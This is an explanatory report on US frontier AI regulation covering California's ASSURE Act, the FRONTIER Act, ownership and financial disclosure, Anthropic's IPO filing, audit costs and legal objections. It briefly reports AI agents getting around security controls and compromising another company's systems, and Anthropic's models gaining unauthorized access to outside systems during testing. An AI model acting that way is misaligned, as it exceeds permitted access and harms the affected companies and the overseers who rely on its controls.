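On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would strengthen California's SB 53. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) argues that the existing law left the state dependent on voluntary reporting. It says it is unclear whether companies had to report any of the past year's incidents, including one that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The lawyer Goli Mahdavi, quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), said that hundreds of AI agents got around security controls in that incident and compromised another company's systems.

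Under the California bill, the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes them as independent safety auditors, but their job differs from the annual audit in Illinois. An annual auditor reconstructs decisions from records, often months later, whereas an evaluator inside the company could learn that a team had cut a test short while there was still time to rerun it. The bill also requires developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them, so the evaluators would have a legal requirement to check against, not just the company's own promises.

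Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*, a reading of the bill's text, that the bill lowers the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations, and treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Under the bill, a developer counts as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This test would cover a well-funded company with no product, which both the current California law and the FRONTIER Act would miss.

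The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. The power to suspend training matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has heard of it. But a mistaken order would be expensive, since the company would keep paying for chips it couldn't use. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce a similar power and sets out in detail when an order expires and how a developer can challenge it.

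Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California Governor Newsom signed two laws in September, one setting standards for independent verification organizations and the other creating a registry of AI evaluators. An early version of the registry bill, summarized in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), set minimum standards for any AI audit required by state law. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether to embed evaluators in companies. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 carries out the recommendations of the Newsom administration's recent report and in places goes beyond them.

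A second California bill, State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and serving customers. An independent party would verify the figures. This is a narrower job than judging safety, and it would suit an auditor with more expertise in data centers than in biology.

Dario Amodei proposed something similar to AB 1 a month earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His outline goes well beyond the publication rules his company proposed in 2025, and he concedes that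 publication is no longer enough, at least for the most capable models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the government assign auditors to companies. Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, a developer that disliked its auditor's findings could look for a more lenient auditor the following year. Assigning auditors would prevent this, but the government would have to find enough qualified people, keep them away from companies they used to work for, and replace those who do the job badly. California's registry would help the government find qualified auditors.

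### Who supports the bills, and where they stand

Only the Illinois law is in place. OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, under which it would face the strictest tier of review. The bill would also override new state requirements on transparency, auditing and incident reports, which would spare OpenAI separate state audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the override targets.

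The FRONTIER Act has little time left to pass, because it lapses if it has not become law when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it under a new number and start over in committee, though OpenAI's endorsement may carry over. The delay would at least let them fix the safety standard and add the missing deadline for the first license.

AB 1 has much more time, since Bauer-Kahan introduced it on the first day of a two-year session. Its sponsors include Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author. Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses the bill, also lists several OpenAI employees who have welcomed it in a personal capacity. The bill still has to pass both houses. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign it. Legislators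 cut audits from SB 53 in 2025 to satisfy opponents, and AB 1 would require far more of the companies than those audits would have.

| | Who is covered | Who does the review | Can the government halt a model? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Auditor hired by the company; yearly compliance audit | No | Law; audits from 2028 |
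| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Auditor hired by the company; yearly compliance audit | Yes, the Secretary of Commerce | Lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The same, plus a licensed IVO hired by the company; adequacy report at least every six months | Yes, the Secretary of Commerce | Same |
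| ASSURE Act (AB 1) | Over 10^25 operations and $100 million a year in frontier research spending | State-assigned evaluators inside the company | Yes, California's Office of Emergency Services | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier developers | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the company | Yes, for risky training | Proposal, not a bill |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training | Auditors assigned by the government | Yes, in an emergency | Proposal, not a bill |

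## The case for disclosing owners, funding and accounts

An auditor checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework has little reason to ask who paid for the model, what investors got in return, or how much of the budget went to safety. Supporters of financial disclosure think those facts explain much of how a developer behaves. A frontier model costs so much to build that its developer depends on whoever supplies the money and chips. An investor may want a product by a certain date, a supplier may require the developer to keep buying its chips, and a safety team can run only the experiments it has enough computing power for. In the United States, a private company can keep nearly all of this information confidential.

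The proposals cover a company's owners, the terms of its deals with investors and suppliers, its audited accounts, and how it divides its spending and compute between safety and making models more capable. Officials worried about foreign influence mostly care about owners, competition authorities about deals, and investors about accounts. People worried about dangerous AI tend to care most about the division of spending and compute, which no American law yet requires a company to disclose.

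### Naming the owners

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer would have to file a statement of its owners with the Commerce Department before building or running a frontier model. A private developer would have to name all beneficial owners of 5% or more, including those who hold their stake through intermediaries, and everyone who had held 5% in the past five years. A publicly traded developer would name only current owners of 50% or more. The penalty for a missing or false statement would be $10,000 a day.

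New York has already enacted the same thresholds in the RAISE Act. The act's registration section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires companies to renew their statements every two years instead of every year and sets a fine of $1,000 a day. The state has opened registration, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

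The public may never see these statements. Under both measures, officials must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The list will probably contain only company names, although a list of names alone would hardly need a rule excluding contact details. A journalist could request the federal statements under freedom of information law, because the FRONTIER Act's exemption for IVO reports doesn't cover them. But a private company would probably argue that its shareholder list is confidential business information.

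The 5% rule will also cover very few companies. Of the five main American developers, only OpenAI is neither listed nor owned by a listed company, and it is preparing to list. Google and Meta are listed, xAI belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, and Anthropic listed on 19 November, six weeks before New York's deadline.

The 50% rule misses large minority shareholders in Anthropic. Amazon was due to own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values the two stakes at over $300 billion and notes that both companies rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing AI. New York won't require Anthropic to name either of them, or to name FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange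 that held about 8% of the company until its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024.

The lighter duty for listed companies makes sense if the public can get the information elsewhere. Securities rules require anyone who holds more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose that stake. But Amazon and Google hold Anthropic Class N shares, which generally have no vote, so the rule doesn't apply to them. Their exact stakes are public because Anthropic disclosed them in the filing for its listing, and it may not have to keep doing so.

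Ownership percentages also don't show who controls a company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares. A company owned by the seven founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no share of the profits, while a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic will have to name its founders' company if New York takes a 50% "interest" to mean votes, but won't have to name anyone if it means a financial stake.

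### The terms of the deals

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships. The commission's staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had obtained equity, rights to some of the developers' revenue, and rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on the cloud companies' services. The cloud companies also gained access to sensitive technical and business information.

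The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and for rivals to get chips and engineers. These are concerns about competition, and the staff did not try to establish whether the terms affected safety. The terms are also hard for the public to learn, since the commission had to use its legal powers to get them and still withheld many specifics as confidential.

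Most of what outsiders have learned since then came from Anthropic's partners. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* draws on Amazon's quarterly report, which records $8 billion of loans that convert into shares and an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, SpaceX's listing documents revealed a contract under which Anthropic reportedly pays xAI, a direct rival, $1.25 billion a month for compute. Court disclosures in early 2025 revealed Google's stake of roughly 14%, according to the investment-services firm Allocations. Outsiders could therefore learn about a private developer's deals if its partner happened to be publicly listed or a lawsuit led to their disclosure.

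These contracts matter for safety because they affect the cost of slowing down. If Anthropic found a serious problem in a new model and delayed it for six months, the xAI contract alone would cost the company $7.5 billion, unless it could cancel the contract or use the chips for something else. Only the contract would show whether it could do either. Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, according to Fortune (2026).

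A large bill doesn't prove that a company is cutting corners. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford that delay if its managers wanted it. An outsider who saw only the contract or only the bank balance would misjudge the pressure on Anthropic.

### How large developers stayed private

American companies must publish regular accounts once they list on a stock exchange, and a company with enough shareholders must do so even if it never lists. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that the 2012 JOBS Act let AI developers avoid this duty to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They say the old limit of 500 shareholders of record compelled Google and Facebook to go public as they grew. The Act raised the limit to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not "accredited investors"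 (roughly, people with high incomes or substantial wealth), and stopped counting employees who received shares as pay.

An investment vehicle counts as one shareholder, however many people invest in it. A developer could raise money from 2,000 people through ten vehicles with 200 investors each, and only ten shareholders would count towards the limit.

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to count the people behind each investment vehicle and to exempt fewer employees. They also want companies to report publicly once they reach a cap on private fundraising, and suggest $1 billion over a company's lifetime or 250 shareholders. Any frontier developer would reach the $1 billion cap early. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz.

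Stock market listings are making this proposal partly unnecessary. SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had all filed draft listing documents by June 2026, and investors expect OpenAI to list in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If OpenAI does, all five main American developers will belong to companies that publish audited accounts, without any change in the law.

The proposal would still change when outsiders see the figures. Anthropic began work in 2021 and first published its accounts in October 2026, months after the government had restricted its models on security grounds. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC, and it published the filing almost five months later. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company only has to publish its drafts 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. OpenAI's accounts could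 therefore stay private until shortly before it lists.

A listing may also reveal less when the developer is part of a much bigger company. Google's AI lab shares a set of accounts with a search engine and an advertising business, so an investor can't simply look up what the lab spends.

### What Anthropic had to reveal

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Whether it made a profit depends on the measure.

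| Measure, January to June 2026 | Result | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | Loss of $80.7 billion | Includes a $72.4 billion charge because notes that convert into shares had risen in value |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.7 billion | Leaves out the charge on the notes |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of $1.6 billion | Also leaves out pay in the form of shares, and non-cash gifts to charity |
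| Cash from operations | Inflow of $3.9 billion | Counts cash received and paid out by the business |

If Anthropic had been free to choose which figures to publish, it could have announced only the third or fourth, and a critic with a leaked page could have quoted only the first. With the full accounts, readers can see that the $80.7 billion loss mostly reflects Anthropic's rising value and is weak evidence of whether it can pay for safety research.

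Some of the details bear directly on safety. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security testing. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. For the first half of the year alone, that would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. A transparency report might describe the company's rules against misuse and how it enforces them, but the revenue figure shows how much Anthropic earned from these customers before catching them, and so how much revenue it could lose by catching them sooner.

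Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by its competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Google may have no ordinary vote in the company, but renting it computing power and selling its models probably gives them more influence than a few board seats would.

Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and that the company tells investors it will lose to rivals without it. An official trying to learn how far a company plans to automate its research would find this disclosure more useful than most safety frameworks. Anthropic made the disclosure because investors could sue the company for hiding an important part of its strategy.

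*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the same filing that Mowshowitz used to put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even a reader with the accounts needs to know exactly which contracts a total includes.

### Two figures for OpenAI's revenue

In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI had annualized revenue (usually one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the figure comparable with earlier ones was about $50 billion. Sources said the higher number counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

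Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $40. The developer could report $100 of revenue and a $40 cost, or just $60 of revenue. It earns $60 either way, but switching from the second method to the first would raise its reported revenue by two-thirds without any increase in sales.

Neither method is necessarily wrong. Under accounting rules, how a developer records a sale depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it, so two developers with different contracts may have to record similar sales differently. But in September, readers didn't know which method the figures used. Comparing OpenAI's $50 billion with Anthropic's revenue would have made OpenAI look smaller than it was under Anthropic's method, and comparing the $70 billion with OpenAI's earlier figures would have exaggerated its growth.

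Audited accounts would have reduced the confusion because a company must state its method in them and apply it consistently. Some confusion would have remained, since annualized revenue is not a standard accounting measure and journalists would probably still report it between filings. The distinction also matters for laws that use revenue to decide which developers they cover.

### AI incidents as news for investors

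Strauss and colleagues also want the SEC to ask listed companies about AI. These companies file an annual report on Form 10-K and, within four business days of certain important events, a short notice on Form 8-K. Since 2023, they have had to report serious cyberattacks on Form 8-K and describe in the annual report how they manage that risk. Strauss and colleagues propose similar disclosures for AI, starting with SEC guidance on how the existing rules apply.

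The annual section would cover how a company uses AI, how it tests and monitors its systems, which executives and directors are responsible, and which outside suppliers it depends on. The company would label the main facts in a machine-readable format so that analysts could compare companies. Under the new Form 8-K item, it would report any AI incident that had a material effect on the business. Examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage, an error that forces the company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on.

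Whether an effect is material depends on how much it would matter to investors. For uncertain events, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect. A dangerous new ability in a model would not by itself trigger a report. Strauss and colleagues chose this standard because they consider technical thresholds arbitrary and want a test that courts and companies already understand.

To show that companies leave investors poorly informed, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 notices about AI that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Most were about commercial matters such as licensing and cloud agreements, and safety rarely came up. A language model classified the tone of the notices with enough text, rating 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Companies often filed under a voluntary catch-all item, which the researchers take as a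 sign that companies didn't know where AI news belonged.

This offers only limited support for the proposal. Companies use Form 8-K to announce deals, so the tone would probably be positive even if they were hiding nothing. A stronger test would start with known AI failures and check whether the companies involved had reported them. The data do show that investors currently learn little about AI risk from these notices, and a dedicated item would at least make it easier to notice when a company reports nothing. The cyberattack rule offers some evidence on whether companies would then behave better.

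### How much goes to safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Outsiders can't tell how far any developer is from that target. Companies report what they spend on research and development, but accounting rules don't require a separate figure for safety.

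OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work. Many people remember the promise as 20% of OpenAI's compute, which would have been a much larger commitment.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. Its promise would then have been worth 20 units, which it might have delivered at once or at five units a year. If its total grew to 1,000 units, OpenAI could keep the promise in full by giving the team 2% of its compute. To check the promise, an outsider would have needed to know the starting total, the schedule, and which projects counted, none of which OpenAI published.

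The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute. This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI did not deliver what the team expected, but it came ten months after the promise, from people who had left or who spoke anonymously. A quarterly figure would have revealed the shortfall while the team still existed and its leaders could have used the embarrassment to argue for more compute.

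California's SB 27 would produce such a figure by requiring monthly reports and an independent check on how developers divide their compute. Requiring companies to publish the figure seems better than setting a minimum. A company that had to spend a third of its budget on safety could meet the target by relabeling other work, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. It could also relabel under a disclosure rule, but it would have less reason to, and a sudden jump in the safety share would invite questions if the law required the same definitions every year. The figure would still measure only effort, since a team with good ideas and 5% of the compute may achieve more than one with 20%.

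### Harm to people who own no shares

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that Anthropic directs its candor about AI's risks to the wrong people, its investors. About 30% of the filing covers risks, including catastrophes, lost jobs and AI agents that escape control, but only as things that might cost Anthropic money. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions people losing their skills. Chakravorti's own register of 103 AI harms includes doctors whose skills declined and people whom a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, all of whom could be harmed whether or not they owned shares.

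The usual reply is that harm to the public tends to hurt shareholders too, through lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. Chakravorti partly agrees, and expects future investors to bear some of these costs. Anthropic's disclosures about unauthorized access and rule-breaking customers also support the reply, because the public learned of these risks to people other than investors from a document written for investors.

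The reply holds for ordinary harms but not for the largest ones. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and its models have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion a year, or 0.1% of their investment. A reasonable investor might not care much about that, while the public would bear at least nine-tenths of the expected damage. The gap widens as the possible catastrophe gets bigger, which is a flaw in a rule meant to reveal catastrophic risk.

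Securities law can still make companies disclose facts that safety laws don't require, under penalties that companies take seriously. To require the remaining facts, a legislature would have to change whose interests determine what counts as important. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm its products cause other people. It would state who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

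Disclosure rules could build on a legal duty Anthropic already has. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, it must report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti finds that these reports describe Anthropic's efforts more than its results, and a stricter rule could change that. But Google and Meta are ordinary corporations, so a legislature that relied on this duty would leave them out.

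## The objections: cost, secrecy, regulatory capture and weak enforcement

Some critics expect disclosure and audits to waste money, leak secrets and protect the biggest companies from competition. Others think these measures are so weak that they mostly help dangerous companies look responsible.

### What audits would cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a limited audit (AAL-1) could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one (AAL-2) $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Automation might lower these costs, but auditors might need to spend more on computing power as the risks grow.

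A developer in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, an average of about $3.3 billion a year. A yearly AAL-2 audit at $1 million would add 0.03% to that annual spending, and a $5 million audit would add 0.15%. For a developer that barely reaches the bill's lower tier by spending $1 billion in three years, the same audits would add 0.3% and 1.5%.

The auditor's fee may be the smaller part of the cost, as American companies learned from section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Section 404 makes managers of listed companies assess their own financial controls, and larger companies must also pay an outside auditor to check those controls. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission predicted that the work would cost an average company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. A 2005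 survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, an association of senior finance staff, found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. Those companies were large, with average revenue of $5 billion, and their finance staff had an incentive to complain, but the official forecast was still much too low.

Only $1.30 million of the $4.36 million went to the auditor. Consultants, software and other outside help cost $1.72 million, and employees' time cost $1.34 million. If AI audits had the same ratio of total cost to fee, an audit with a $5 million fee would cost about $17 million in total. That is only 0.5% of $3.3 billion, so the largest developers could afford these audits even if the estimates were several times too low.

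The cost objection is stronger for smaller companies. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that listed companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion. Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) used the $75 million cutoff for early compliance to isolate the law's effects, and found that the law made reported earnings more conservative, as intended, but reduced the market value of small companies overall. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted small companies from the outside audit.

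Exemptions can have side effects too. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found signs that some companies invested less and paid out more cash to stay small enough to qualify. An AI developer might similarly stop training a model just below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A safety regulator might welcome that, unless better algorithms had made the smaller model as dangerous as a larger one.

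Expert time is harder to replace than money. To find out whether a company's biological safeguards work, an auditor has to question the few people who built them, probably in the busy weeks before a release. If ten specialists each gave a fifth of their time for three months, the company would lose the equivalent of six months of one specialist's work on the safeguards. Some of the audit work would be useful anyway, since assembling evidence can reveal a missing test. But a company that had to repeat it for several states, a federal assessor and the European Union could reasonably complain.

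### Leaks and delays

An auditor can leak valuable information through the questions they ask their next client. If those questions reveal that a rival spent six months on a training method that failed, the client could save the same six months. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk when several companies share an auditor, and there are so few qualified auditors that the five main American developers could hardly avoid sharing. Even in financial auditing, which has long-established confidentiality rules, Daniel Aobdia's *Proprietary Information Spillovers and Supplier Choice* (2015) found that rivals with more to lose from leaks were less likely to use the same auditor.

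Auditing firms would also be a new target for foreign spies. A firm that served all five developers could hold secrets from each of them, with a much smaller security team than any of its clients. Export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some of the material, which would shrink the pool of auditors further.

Secure offices, sealed hardware and contracts can reduce the risk that an audit leaks a developer's secrets. Developers already accept similar risks in return for money and chips, as the Federal Trade Commission's findings on their cloud partners show. A developer that shares secrets with a competitor for commercial reasons has a weak argument for withholding all of them from an auditor.

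The secrecy objection is weak against the compliance audits in current law, which don't require the details of how a model is trained, but much stronger against the AAL-3 audits that could catch deliberate deception.

The complaint about delay also applies more to some proposals than others. The yearly audits in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act don't delay releases, but Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait would slow development directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Critics can use the same reasoning against his shorter delay, since a rival country would not have to wait.

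Anthropic has shown that it can tolerate some delay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the company recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A law would impose the same delay on its American competitors, so no American company would fall behind the others by being careful. The law would not bind Chinese developers, which is why Amodei also wants export controls on chips and an agreement with China.

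According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chair of his science and technology council, would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Companies would release models when they liked and pay for any harm the models caused. Europe's strict product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability doesn't require inspectors or delay releases, but victims have to find out what went wrong, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Published safety plans and audit reports would help them prove their case. Liability also can't deter a company from risking damage far larger than it could pay for, so it would work better alongside audits than as a replacement for them.

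### Rules that only incumbents can afford

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit, which is called regulatory capture. An established company may welcome an expensive rule if it hurts a new competitor more. Sacks made this charge against Amodei's November plan within hours of its publication. He described its requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", according to VandeHei and Allen, and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

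A sensible testing rule can still favor large companies, as one did among American toymakers. After Mattel and others recalled millions of toys in 2007, many of them for lead paint, Congress required outside testing of children's products. Regulators then let Mattel use its own laboratories, as long as it kept them independent of the rest of the company. Small toymakers had no laboratories and had to pay outside ones.

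Some supporters of regulation also suspect regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that his advocacy has drawn accusations of capture.

Sacks's objection depends heavily on where a law sets its thresholds. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his complaint that a threshold of 10^25 operations is about one-hundredth of the compute used to train leading models. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would take about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, which many startups could raise. A leading model at 10^27 operations would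 cost about $1.4 billion at the same hourly price.

But most of these laws and proposals also have a financial test. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover models above 10^25 operations only if their developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The table shows how four sets of thresholds would apply to hypothetical companies.

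| Invented company | California SB 53, duties of large developers | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Anthropic's June framework | ASSURE Act (AB 1), large developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: trains with 2 × 10^25 operations, spends $60 million a year on AI, earns $20 million | No | No | No | No |
| Growing startup: 3 × 10^25 operations, spends $150 million a year on frontier research, earns $80 million | No | No | No | Yes |
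| Research lab: 2 × 10^26 operations, spends $2 billion a year on frontier research, earns nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retailer: customizes a downloaded model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, spends $20 million a year on AI, earns $100 billion from shops | Unclear | No | No | No |

Under these thresholds, neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's framework would burden an ordinary startup with audits. California's ASSURE Act would cover the growing startup, and hosting state evaluators could be a serious burden for a company of that size. Sacks had also objected in October to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed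 compute threshold does cover more companies as chips get cheaper, but the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds to prevent this.

The retailer's position is unclear because California counts the compute from a model's original training as well as any later fine-tuning. If the retailer has to count the original developer's compute as its own, customizing someone else's model would make it a large frontier developer. This is close to Sacks's worry about custom models. American legislators could avoid the problem by copying the European Commission's guidelines, which generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the changes used more than a third of the original training compute.

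Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them the cost of compliance. Customers could impose that cost anyway, for example if a bank asked every AI supplier for the kind of audit report that the biggest ones have to publish. The FRONTIER Act would also impose costs on smaller developers directly. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, and it could face penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, the same maximum as for OpenAI.

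Large companies could gain more by influencing the standards than by making them expensive. Khan observes that OpenAI's proposal would have a government office develop tests with the companies it evaluates. Khan also notes that the most technically capable company can keep influencing a body that updates its own standards. An incumbent could steer an evaluator toward tests its own models pass easily. Khan's safeguard is the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure, in which officials publish a draft, take public comments and explain each change. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to follow it.

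The same bill's deadlines slightly favor incumbents. Companies already in the top tier would have up to a year after a suitable assessor became available to hire one, while a company that reached the tier later would have 90 days. But a company with $5 billion in revenue would have a weak case for calling itself a struggling newcomer.

If lawmakers answer the capture objection by exempting small developers, they leave some risks uncovered. Safety advocates cited by VandeHei and Allen point out that people can download small models and customize them until few safeguards remain. A yearly company audit would do little about this, because the original developer no longer controls the copies. Testing a model before publishing its weights would be more useful, and could cost much less than auditing the whole company.

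### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech, including those that order a company to publish information. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information about their services. Courts examine most other compelled statements more strictly. President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose or report information.

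Opponents can cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court found that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that its view of whether a model might cause a catastrophe is also a controversial opinion.

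Two California climate laws suggest which disclosure requirements courts might allow. One requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires them to describe the financial risks they face from climate change. In November 2025 the same appeals court blocked the climate-risk law while it considered an appeal, but did not block the emissions law. The order was temporary and did not settle the constitutional question. If the court's final rulings followed the same pattern, a law requiring AI companies to report compute figures would be more likely to survive a challenge than one requiring them to describe catastrophic risks.

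xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. SB 53 is easier to defend on trade secrets because it lets companies redact them, but xAI's suit shows that developers may challenge even a requirement that sounds purely factual.

Supporters have a good answer to the constitutional objection where safety frameworks are concerned. SB 53 asks a company to describe its own procedures, and the state doesn't tell it which risks to consider likely or what to think of them. X Corp. had to take positions on political arguments between its users, whereas a developer only explains how it tests its own product. Confidential reports carry less constitutional risk than published ones, though they still compel a company to provide information.

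A requirement to publish audit findings may be harder to defend. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company whose assessor called its safeguards inadequate would have to post the criticism on its own website, even if it disagreed. Listed companies already publish their financial auditors' opinions, but those auditors follow settled rules, and AI assessors don't yet have comparable ones for judging catastrophic risk. Congress could avoid much of the problem by having the government publish the findings, which would give the public the same information without making the company present someone else's opinion.

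### One national rule or several state ones

Developers argue that a national market needs a single set of rules. A company can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state would in effect set the rules for the country. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the parts that the California, New York and Illinois laws share and override state laws on the same risks, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

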